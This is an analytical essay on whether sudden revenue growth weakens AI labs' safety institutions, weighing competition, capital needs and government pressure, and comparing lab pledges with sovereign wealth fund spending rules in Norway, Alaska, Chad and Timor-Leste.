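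The amount an employee would lose by leaving matters more than how rich they are. Suppose two engineers were each granted shares worth $20 million. The first has sold $15 million of them and would forfeit the other $5 million by leaving now. The second has sold none and would forfeit $15 million. They may look equally wealthy, but resigning over a dangerous release would cost the second engineer three times as much.

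A stock market listing can make staff more independent over time. Before a listing, employees can sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, as OpenAI's staff were hoping to do when the board dismissed Altman. After a listing, they can usually sell whatever shares they have earned once a waiting period of some months ends. If wealth frees people to speak, more of Anthropic's employees should resign and give safety as their reason after the waiting period than before it. If that number stays flat while total departures rise, the money has probably made it easier to leave without making anyone more willing to object.

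## Separating the effect of money from other causes

Anthropic loosened its pause rule and gave its founders a lasting majority of the general vote in the year its revenue grew fastest, but the money may not have caused these changes. A lab could make the same changes because of competition, a need for capital, fast hiring, an honest change of mind or government pressure. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a bigger safety budget won't stop managers from cutting a test short if they fear that a rival will release first.

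### Five other explanations

Competition is the most obvious alternative explanation. A lab that holds back a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if its income has been flat for years. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom" and make AI's risks worse.

Competition can also make labs more careful. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Competition for recruits could explain why Anthropic now publishes more about its models' dangers than it did in 2025 but has weakened its duty to pause. Recruits can see a published report, and it costs the company little to produce. A pause costs much more and gives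 rivals time to catch up.

Needing capital is almost the opposite of receiving a windfall, since the lab makes concessions because it has too little money. 杨 reports in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发* that in June 2026 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called model training extremely capital-intensive and said public markets suited it well. Investors who supply that much money can ask for faster growth in return.

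Fast hiring may dilute a founding culture. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives the company's revenue per employee as $1.4 million in September 2025 and more than $6.6 million a year later. If these figures use the previous twelve months' revenue, as they appear to, the staff grew from roughly 2,000 to 5,300. Even if nobody left, about 60% of employees in September 2026 had been there for less than a year.

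A lab may also revise a rule because the rule doesn't work. Anthropic's first reason for rewriting its policy was that its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A lab with little money would have had the same problem.

Finally, the government may put pressure on a lab. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

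These explanations, and the windfall itself, lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When checks weaken | Which labs change most | What happens when revenue slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall | After an unexpected jump in sales or cash | Those with the steepest rise | Testing recovers within about a year, though rewritten rules may stay |
| Competition | When a rival catches up or releases a strong model | Those in the closest race, rich or poor | Pressure stays or grows, since a rival may be taking the sales |
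| Need for capital | Before a funding round or a large contract | Those losing the most money | Checks weaken further |
| Fast hiring | Gradually, in the year or two after a hiring surge | Those whose staff grew fastest | The decline levels off as hiring slows |
| Honest revision | After a rule fails in practice | Those with the most detailed rules | Nothing changes |
| Government pressure | After a threat, an order or an election | Those that most need the government's business or permission | Little changes, unless the lab comes to need government contracts more |

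The explanations can overlap. If a lab used its windfall to hire thousands of people who cared less about safety, the hiring would be how the money weakened safety, not a separate cause. Revenue also attracts rivals, so a windfall can intensify the competition that later weakens safety rules.

### Anthropic's changes beside its revenue

Anthropic's revenue for each quarter since the start of 2025 can be calculated partly from Huxiu's figures from the prospectus. For example, revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.555 billion, 1,368% more than a year earlier, so the earlier figure must have been about $0.8 billion. Revenue for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's total of $4.585 billion minus the other three quarters. Both third-quarter figures come from the amended prospectus, which put revenue for July to September 2026 at $16.96 billion, slightly above the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz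 had earlier cited from Bloomberg.

| Quarter | Revenue | Loosened a check or concentrated control | Moved the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.4 billion | Dropped a promise to prepare tests for new danger levels early | |
| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | Narrowed its security standard | |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | | |
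| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Replaced most of its duty to pause | Trust gained the right to elect most directors |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Left a trust-elected director's seat empty | Restricted Claude Mythos Preview |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Asked shareholders to approve extra votes for the founders | Promised outside evaluators employee-like access |
| October–December 2026 | Not yet published | Issued the founders' special share | Delayed its next model |

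Anthropic first loosened its policy before it was earning $1 billion a quarter. It then did not change the policy in the second half of 2025, although quarterly revenue rose about two and a half times between the second quarter and the fourth. Neither fact suggests that the rules weaken whenever sales jump. But revenue was already growing very fast in early 2025, up from $41 million in all of 2023, so someone who dates the windfall from 2024 could still argue that the money came before the loosening.

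The February 2026 rewrite is the most important loosening, and it came midway through a quarter in which revenue more than doubled. However, Anthropic probably spent months drafting the new version, so the work may have begun when the company was much poorer. According to Huxiu, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160% of its revenue in 2025, compared with 48% in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic began to rethink the pause in 2025, a shortage of money would explain the timing at least as well as a surplus.

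Government pressure on Anthropic reached a crisis point in the same month. It can't explain the rewrite directly, because the dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, and the company refused to give way on that. But Anthropic cited the political climate as one of its reasons for the rewrite. A hostile government also made a law restraining rivals less likely in the near future, which would make a pause by one company riskier. Fast hiring is a weaker explanation for the rewrite, because the founders were still running the company, but it better explains former employees' complaints about the culture.

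The wording of the new rule is better evidence of Anthropic's motive than its date. Anthropic must now delay a highly capable model mainly when it has a clear lead or when all its close rivals are demonstrably safer. If it had a clear lead, a delay would still postpone sales of the new model, but few customers would leave for a competitor. A company that worried mostly about postponed sales would have little reason to keep the duty when it leads but drop it in a close race. The rule makes more sense if Anthropic was worried about falling behind. This argument isn't conclusive, because the bar for "highly capable" is so high that the duty to delay may never apply.

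### New money, old money and very little money

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google and Meta, which have long been wealthy, also retreated from their pause commitments. If so, new revenue can't be the only cause. Other possible causes are competition and a change in the political mood, which would have affected all four companies. All four may also have found their rules hard to apply.

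But the reviewers' finding doesn't show how far each company went. Anthropic and OpenAI could have loosened their rules more than the other two, in which case money might still have contributed. The four decisions also weren't independent, because a lab that sees a rival drop a promise has an excuse to do the same.

Google isn't a perfect comparison either, because its own money may not be enough to fund its plans. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions that Google intended to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, so Google's managers could feel some of the same pressure to please investors.

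Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, but their finances diverged in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its pause rule as its sales grew rapidly, whereas OpenAI reorganized its Preparedness work while it was losing money and its revenue was behind plan. If both changes weakened safety, a windfall can explain only Anthropic's. Competition could explain both, but each change could also have had a separate cause.

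Labs with almost no revenue would be the best test of how competition affects safety institutions without a rush of money, but they provide little evidence so far. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and said this would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. Outsiders know too little about its internal checks to judge whether any have weakened.

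xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, already had a low grade from the Future of Life Institute in 2024, when its sales were small. A lab clearly doesn't need a windfall to have weak checks. But a lab that starts with few checks has few to lose, so xAI is poor evidence about erosion. SpaceX has since become its owner, which changed its management and its finances together.

With only four companies, even a perfect pattern would be weak evidence. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had both weakened their safety institutions more than Google and Meta had. There are six ways to choose two companies out of four, so that result would occur by chance one time in six.

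### What the labs say about slowing down

Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower AI development for much of 2026, nearly always on the condition that others slow down too. In June, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. According to 杨, they also warned that whoever kept going while others paused might take the lead. They thought an agreement would be harder to check than a nuclear treaty, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

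In September, Amodei set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

1. Labs give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to only the first step without waiting for others. Amodei wrote that the second step needed the whole industry, and that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult without government support. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

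Anthropic took much the same position with investors. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as meaning that the company will accept embedded evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

OpenAI's position has been similar. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). The following month he told them that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for an agreement. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relays The Information, adds that Altman favoured an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He rejected letting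 one company get so far ahead that it could stop all the others.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two argued cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

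In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent power from concentrating, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Part of the rivalry is therefore between countries, and would continue even if none of the labs made any money.

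Both companies have nevertheless slowed down on their own for short periods. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial" and that the company moved more than 100 staff to safety work. OpenAI described its September training pause as having "a real competitive cost".

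Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The difference of 46 to 76 days is a rough measure of how much extra delay Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too. That difference may shrink, because Anthropic calls its own waiting period an experiment and could lengthen it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

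### Why this points to rivalry more than riches

A delay can cost a lab money in two ways. It postpones the extra sales that a new model would bring, which happens whether or not other labs wait. It also gives customers time to leave for a rival, but only if the rival keeps going. A lab will agree to slow down with others but refuse to do so alone when

L < B < L + S

where L is the value of the postponed sales, S is the value of the customers lost to rivals, and B is the most that the lab would give up for the extra safety.

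If wealth alone held the labs back, L would be larger than B and they would also oppose a joint slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want one. If they mean it, the fear of losing customers to a rival (S) must be what stops them from going further alone.

A windfall can strengthen a lab's fear of losing customers to rivals. Suppose a lab sells $17 billion a quarter, and a three-month delay would postpone 5% of those sales. If its rivals didn't delay too, it would lose another 15% to departing customers. The delay would then cost $0.85 billion if everyone slowed down and $3.4 billion if the lab slowed down alone. Managers willing to give up at most $2 billion for the extra safety would agree to a joint delay but refuse to slow down alone. If the lab sold only $1.7 billion a quarter, slowing down alone would cost $0.34 billion, and the same managers would do it. The larger revenue changes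 their decision even though the rivalry is equally strong in both cases.

The labs' statements therefore suggest that rivalry is part of the cause, but they don't rule out that money adds to it. The statements are also easy to make, since a lab that calls for a joint slowdown gives up nothing until somebody agrees to one. A lab could also support the idea because it expects the talks to fail.

A company may also want a joint slowdown for commercial reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for limits. If everyone slowed down equally, the leader would stay in front. OpenAI also supports shared limits, but that can't be its reason, since it has been growing more slowly than Anthropic. Both companies could still benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

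According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay and the waiting period. This is some evidence that investors didn't object to Anthropic acting alone and weren't demanding speed above all else, but one morning's rise could reflect other news.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

Researchers can't assign windfalls to labs at random, and the possible causes of a lab's caution often occur together. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, it had just dealt with the attack on Hugging Face, and Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. When Altman discussed a joint pause in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A lab that can't serve more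 customers loses less by delaying a model, so the shortage may partly explain OpenAI's caution.

Internal records would be much more informative than press releases:

- Dated drafts of a safety policy would show when managers began to rethink a rule, and whether they were discussing rivals, money or failed tests at the time.
- Old revenue forecasts would show which increases came as a surprise. Under the windfall explanation, checks should weaken more after a surprise than after growth that the lab had planned for.
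- A record of how many days testers asked for and received before each release would show whether managers cut the time when sales were rising or when a rival was about to launch.
- Funding contracts would show whether investors had tied money to growth or to release dates.
- Staff surveys that separated new hires from earlier ones would show whether newcomers cared less about safety or whether everyone's views had changed.

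Court rulings could help isolate the effect of government pressure because Anthropic doesn't control their timing. In August 2026 a district court largely sided with the company against the Department of War, and in September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation. If Anthropic loosened its rules soon after a defeat but not after a victory, government pressure would be a more likely cause.

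The next slowdown in revenue should be the most useful test. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors examine whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. If a lab's sales fell short and its testers got more time, the earlier boom would look like the cause of the rushed testing. If managers cut testing time further, competition or a shortage of capital would be a more likely cause. A binding limit on all the leading labs would test the role of competition, because competition could no longer explain why a lab rushed its safety work if its rivals also had to wait.

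## Rules that set money aside

Governments that expect a windfall sometimes decide in advance how to use the money. Many put it in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund often financed by oil or mineral income, and limit how much they can withdraw each year. An AI company could similarly ring-fence money or computing power, which means setting it aside for one purpose under a rule that limits other uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have already made several promises about money. Governments' rules have a longer record than these promises, most of which are too recent or too vague to judge by their results.

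### How a fund and a spending rule work

Norway's fund is the largest in the world, worth about $2.1 trillion in late 2025. The government pays its net income from oil and gas into the fund, which invests it abroad. Parliament then passes a budget that spends more than the state collects from everything except oil, and the fund covers the difference. A guideline from 2001 limits that difference to the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the state spends the return and keeps the capital:

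S = r × F

F is the value of the fund, r is the expected return and S is the amount the government can spend. The government put r at 4% in 2001 and lowered it to 3% starting with the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*.

Suppose high gas prices bring in an extra 500 billion kroner in one year. Under a 3% rule, the government can spend about 15 billion of it each year and has to save the rest. If prices collapse the year after, it can still spend the 15 billion. A government without such a rule could spend all 500 billion at once and then have to cut its budget, which is the cycle Karl described in Venezuela.

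The limit applies to the underlying budget deficit, which excludes tax revenue lost in a recession and the extra spending on unemployment benefits. A domestic recession therefore doesn't force the government to cut services.

A fund doesn't achieve much if the government can borrow freely, because the government can run up debts while it saves. For this reason Mihalyi and Fernández (2018), in *How Did Fiscal Rules Hold Up in the Commodity Price Crash?*, count limits on withdrawals as fiscal rules only when a country combines them with other limits. They define a fiscal rule as a lasting numerical limit on a government's spending, deficit or debt.

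A government can also follow a rule and still become more dependent on the money. Norway's planned spending from the fund rose from 410 billion kroner in 2024 to 579 billion in 2026, or from 21.5% to 26.8% of the budget. The government stayed within the guideline because the fund had grown too, mostly through investment gains. The ministry warns that the budget is now more exposed to a lasting fall in the fund's value. According to *Fiscal management of oil resources in booms and busts* (Economic Research Forum, 2018), which draws on Norway's experience, a lax spending rule can even make booms and slumps worse.

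### Norway's spending limit and its ethical rules

Norway's spending limit has held for 25 years, although it is an agreement among political parties rather than a law. Norway kept to it when oil prices crashed, and then made it stricter. For 2027 the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). The November budget deal added 7.4 billion kroner (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026)), which raises the share by only about 0.03 percentage points.

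The crash was not a very hard test, however. The spending limit depends on the size of the fund rather than the year's oil income, so Norway could keep spending when the oil price fell.

A different rule for the same fund did not last. Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, manages the fund, and an independent Council on Ethics used to recommend companies for the fund to exclude, for example for human rights abuses or for making certain weapons. In 2021 parliament unanimously affirmed that avoiding such companies was as important as earning a return. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories, and the United States publicly objected.

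Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the oil fund's ethics council had planned to look next at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, because of their work for the Israeli government (The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025)). On November 4, 2025, parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the guidelines, with the governing Labour Party voting against its usual allies (Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025)). Three days later the government suspended all new exclusions on ethical grounds.

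Stoltenberg feared a forced sale of technology shares worth up to $230 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). That was about 11% of the fund. Norway would have received cash for the shares, so it would have lost only any later gains. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said the technology holdings had never been at risk (Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025)). We can't tell who was right, because parliament acted before the council had recommended anything about these companies.

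The Council on Ethics still exists and had nine staff at the start of 2025, as in earlier years. It still investigates companies, but it can only pass information to Norges Bank, which for now cannot exclude companies on ethical grounds. The council recommended 17 exclusions in 2025, and any that the bank had not yet decided on were then treated only as information. The council's *Annual Report 2025* adds that it will not publish the results of its work under the temporary rules.

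A government committee proposed a permanent replacement in October 2026. The council would stay independent but no longer recommend exclusions. Norges Bank would decide what to do, and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). The committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases (Tveitdal, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, 2026). Schjerva argues in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (2026) that the largest technology companies may in practice be mostly safe from exclusion. The government still has to consult the public and make its own proposal, and two of the parties it relies on to pass its budget have attacked the committee's report (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026).

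If the council were a safety institution at an AI lab, this would count as erosion so far, because it has had less authority and visibility for more than a year and nothing equivalent has replaced what it lost. Parliament suspended the rule when following it might have meant selling some of the fund's most valuable holdings, even though Norway was not short of money and its institutions are among the strongest in the world.

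### Alaska's principal and its dividend

Alaska earned $900 million from a single sale of drilling leases in 1969 and spent most of it within a few years. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska pipeline, voters changed the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state has to deposit at least a quarter of its oil royalties there, and can use the principal only for investments that earn income. No legislature has spent the principal, and changing these rules takes a two-thirds vote in both houses and then a majority of voters.

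The constitution doesn't protect the income in the same way. Since 1982 Alaska has paid part of it to nearly every resident as a yearly dividend. Ordinary law sets the formula, which is based on the fund's income over five years. The fund's supporters hoped that residents who received a cheque would defend the fund from politicians, and for a long time this seemed to work. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's income on government.

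Then the price of oil fell, and the state, which has no income tax or general sales tax, ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the formula did not oblige the state to pay, because the constitution leaves spending to the legislature's yearly budget and the governor's veto. The formula is still in the statutes, but legislators have set the amount each year since. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula would have given.

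The dividend had more defenders than almost any other rule of this kind, but they had no legal power to block a cut. They were also divided, since many residents preferred a smaller dividend to new taxes or fewer teachers. And people who defend a dividend don't always protect the fund, because a legislature can please them by withdrawing too much from it.

### Chad and Timor-Leste

Chad adopted its rule before it had any oil income. In 2000 the World Bank agreed to help finance a pipeline from Chad's oilfields through Cameroon to the coast, on condition that Chad controlled how it spent the money. Under a law from 1999, every $100 of royalties and dividends from the oil was to be divided as follows:

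- $10 went to a fund for future generations.
- $72 went to priority areas such as health, education and rural development.
- $13.50 went to general government spending.
- $4.50 went to the region that produced the oil.

A committee that included members from outside the government had to approve the spending.

The oil began to flow in 2003. At the end of 2005 Chad's parliament, which the president's party controlled, abolished the fund for future generations and doubled the share for general spending. It also added security to the list of priority areas, so the government could buy weapons with money that the law had reserved for schools and clinics. The World Bank suspended its loans and froze the account that received the oil income. The two sides compromised in 2006, but in 2008 Chad repaid its pipeline loans early and the bank withdrew.

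The bank was most influential before the pipeline existed, when Chad and the oil companies needed its support. Afterwards it could withhold only its other loans, which mattered less as oil income grew. Inside Chad, the people who stood to gain from the law could not stop parliament from changing it.

Timor-Leste, which set up its Petroleum Fund in 2005, bases its withdrawal rule on expected oil income as well as savings. Its "estimated sustainable income" is 3% of the sum of the fund's balance and the present value of future oil and gas income. The government can withdraw more if it explains to parliament why this is in the country's long-term interest. Parliament has approved larger withdrawals in most years since 2009, often more than twice the sustainable amount.

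Withdrawing more than a fund earns drains it slowly. Suppose a fund of $18 billion earns 3% a year after inflation and receives no new oil money. The country could withdraw $540 million a year forever, but withdrawing $1.3 billion a year would empty the fund in about 18 years. Timor-Leste had reasons to spend more, since it was very poor and had to rebuild after a war, and roads or schools may be worth more to it than foreign shares. But the rule has mainly made the government explain its spending and has not limited it. Similarly, the current version of Anthropic's scaling policy mostly requires an explanation where an earlier version required a pause.

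### How fiscal rules fared in the price crash

Four famous cases could be misleading, so a wider count helps. Mihalyi and Fernández looked at 79 resource-rich countries, found 34 with fiscal rules, and checked what each did in 2015 and 2016, just after commodity prices crashed.

| What the government did | Countries |
|---|---|
| Kept its rules in both years | 6 |
| Suspended them | 4 |
| Broke them | 9 |
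| Broke them and later changed them | 7 |
| Changed them so that the target was easier to meet | 5 |
| Used a well-defined emergency clause | 1 |
| Had only just adopted them | 2 |

Even the six successes are less impressive than they look. Liberia's debt was about half its limit of 60% of GDP. Malaysia officially met its limit, but a later government said its predecessor had left large debts out of the figures. The price of the diamonds Botswana sells had risen since 2013. Colombia is the most convincing case because its income did fall, but its rule allowed a larger deficit in a downturn, so it could comply without deep cuts.

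Some governments changed what counted toward their limits. Ecuador's public debt was close to its limit of 40% of GDP in 2016, when the government stopped counting debts between state bodies. The official figure fell to 26.7%, and the government could borrow more. Mongolia repeatedly raised its debt limit and moved spending to a state development bank that the rules didn't cover.

Putting a rule into law made no clear difference to whether countries followed it. Many countries broke rules that were in legislation, while Norway and Botswana followed theirs without any. None of the countries whose rules came from a regional currency union met them in both years. Only Peru used a proper emergency clause, which let it raise its deficit limit from 1% to 3% of GDP and required it to set out how it would return to 1%.

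This count tests rules only when money runs short. For booms, Mihalyi and Fernández cite earlier research finding that fiscal rules did little to hold back spending in oil-producing countries. Another study they cite found that strong institutions made spending steadier but that rules and funds had no clear effect. Countries that can keep a rule may therefore be the ones that would have managed their spending well without it.

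### What helped a rule survive

| Rule | Who can change or override it | Who would defend it | Did it come before the money? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's spending limit | Parliament, by a simple majority | Most of the political parties | No, about 30 years after the first oil | Held |
| Norway's ethical exclusions | Parliament, by a simple majority | Campaigners and smaller parties | They came when the fund was much smaller | Suspended in 2025 |
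| Alaska's principal | Two-thirds of both houses and the voters | Residents | Yes, for the pipeline income | Held |
| Alaska's dividend formula | The legislature and governor, every year | Residents, but divided | No | Ignored since 2016 |
| Chad's revenue law | A parliament loyal to the president | The World Bank and local activists | Yes | Rewritten after two years |
| Timor-Leste's withdrawal rule | Parliament, every year | Future generations | For most of it | Exceeded in most years |

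Whether a rule that sets money aside lasts seems to depend mostly on whether the people who want the money can change the rule by themselves. In Chad and Timor-Leste they could. In Alaska they could override the dividend but not the protection of the principal, and only the protection of the principal has held, although both rules concerned the same fund and the same voters. Norway is an exception, because parliament could quickly abandon its spending limit, but agreement between rival parties has kept the limit in place without a legal barrier. Mihalyi and Fernández similarly recommend requiring large parliamentary majorities for major changes and seeking support from several parties.

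Defenders can protect a rule only if they can block changes to it. Alaska's voters can veto spending of the principal, but the World Bank lost most of its influence over Chad once the pipeline was built. Future generations cannot vote, although all these rules are partly for their benefit.

Adopting a rule before the money arrives matters less than one might expect, even though it should be easier to promise away income that nobody has yet. Chad made such a promise and went back on it within about two years of the first oil. Norway adopted its limit three decades late. Late rules are also common. Arezki, Imam and colleagues (2025) found in *Shocks and Shields* that countries tend to adopt fiscal rules when they face swings in the prices of their exports.

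Six rules in four places are too few for us to separate the effects of these features from the other differences between Norway and Chad. The Alaskan comparison is the best evidence because so much else stayed the same.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's profit cap was the best-known attempt by a lab to decide in advance where a windfall would go. When the company began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI removed the caps and instead gave the nonprofit a 26% stake, with a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

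Whether the public lost from this depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. Suppose investors had put in $100 billion and their payout was capped at ten times that, or $1 trillion. This example ignores employees' shares and the right to extra stock.

| Total value paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
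| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the stake is worth more to the nonprofit than the cap up to a total of about $1.35 trillion, and less beyond that. The nonprofit therefore gained in ordinary outcomes but gave up most of its claim in the extreme outcome that the cap was meant for.

Like Chad's law, OpenAI's profit cap was in place before the money arrived, and the investors who wanted it removed were also the ones whose money OpenAI needed. SoftBank could have cut a promised $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI's directors could agree to the change, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because the nonprofit's assets belonged to charity. Partly because of their involvement, the nonprofit received a large stake rather than just a promise.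 OpenAI again gave way because it needed capital, not because it had a windfall.

### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This is the closest any leading lab has come to publicly setting aside resources for safety research. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that much and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

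The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, not a fifth of any later total. If the company's computing power had since grown tenfold, OpenAI could have kept the promise with about 2% of the new total. According to Fortune's sources, it was never clear how much the team should get each year, so managers could refuse any single request without plainly breaking the promise.

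OpenAI's pledge was weak on the features that mattered for governments. The managers who wanted the chips for products also controlled the supply. The team promised the chips had strong reason to defend the pledge but could only complain or resign. Although OpenAI made the pledge before most of its growth, it still lapsed without anyone having to repeal it, as Alaska's dividend formula did.

### The windfall clause

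*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large relative to world output. One per cent of world output, for example, is roughly $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned.

The proposal depends on companies signing before the profits arrive, because signing afterwards would cost their shareholders a fortune. A company that thinks such profits very unlikely gives up little by signing early, and it may win goodwill from staff and governments. A contract would also let someone outside the company sue, which OpenAI's computing pledge never did.

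The clause would not have applied to the windfalls of 2026. Anthropic's operating profit in its best quarter was about $1 billion, or $4 billion a year at that rate, which is one three-hundredth of the threshold in the example. A lab could also stay below the threshold by spending its income on more computing power, because the clause applies to profit, not revenue. If a lab did pay, the money would spread the benefits of AI more widely but would not give the lab's safety team any more time or authority.

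### Giving money away and protecting safety work

Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). The shares it set aside were worth about $69 billion at the closing price on November 24, 2026. Managers can't quietly reuse shares that have already left the company, so this gift is much safer than the founders' pledge of most of their wealth, which they can still withdraw.

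The OpenAI Foundation announced in October 2025 that it would initially commit $25 billion to work on health and curing diseases, and on "AI resilience", which means helping society withstand the risks of AI. It set no deadline for spending the whole sum.

These gifts could do a lot of good without protecting safety testing. If Anthropic gave 10% of its stock to charity instead of 5%, its testers would not get more time before a release or more right to delay one. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. Donating stock costs shareholders something, but it doesn't require the company to turn down a sale.

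A charitable foundation could help indirectly by paying for outside evaluators who don't depend on the lab's fees, although the lab would still control their access to its models.

Anthropic's old promise to keep a training pause affordable was much closer to a spending rule than any of its gifts were, because it would have affected how much the company could commit to paying suppliers. But Anthropic could drop the promise without approval from anyone who would have defended it.

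### A safety budget in a boom and a slump

A lab could try to protect its safety work with a rule that sets aside a fixed sum, a share of revenue or a share of its computing power. In the example below, a lab's quarterly revenue rises from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, as Anthropic's did between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, and then falls by 30%, to $11.9 billion. The example also assumes that the lab's quarterly spending on computing rises from $1 billion to $8 billion as revenue grows, and stays at $8 billion after revenue falls because the lab has signed long contracts.

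| Rule | Revenue of $1.4 billion | Revenue of $17 billion | Revenue of $11.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of $70 million | $70 million | $70 million | $70 million |
| 5% of revenue | $70 million | $850 million | $595 million |
| 7% of computing | $70 million | $560 million | $560 million |

All three rules give the same budget at first. The fixed sum stays in place through the slump, but it stops being enough long before then. Its share of revenue falls from 5% to 0.4% at the peak, and it pays for less than 1% of the lab's computing at a time when the models need more testing than before.

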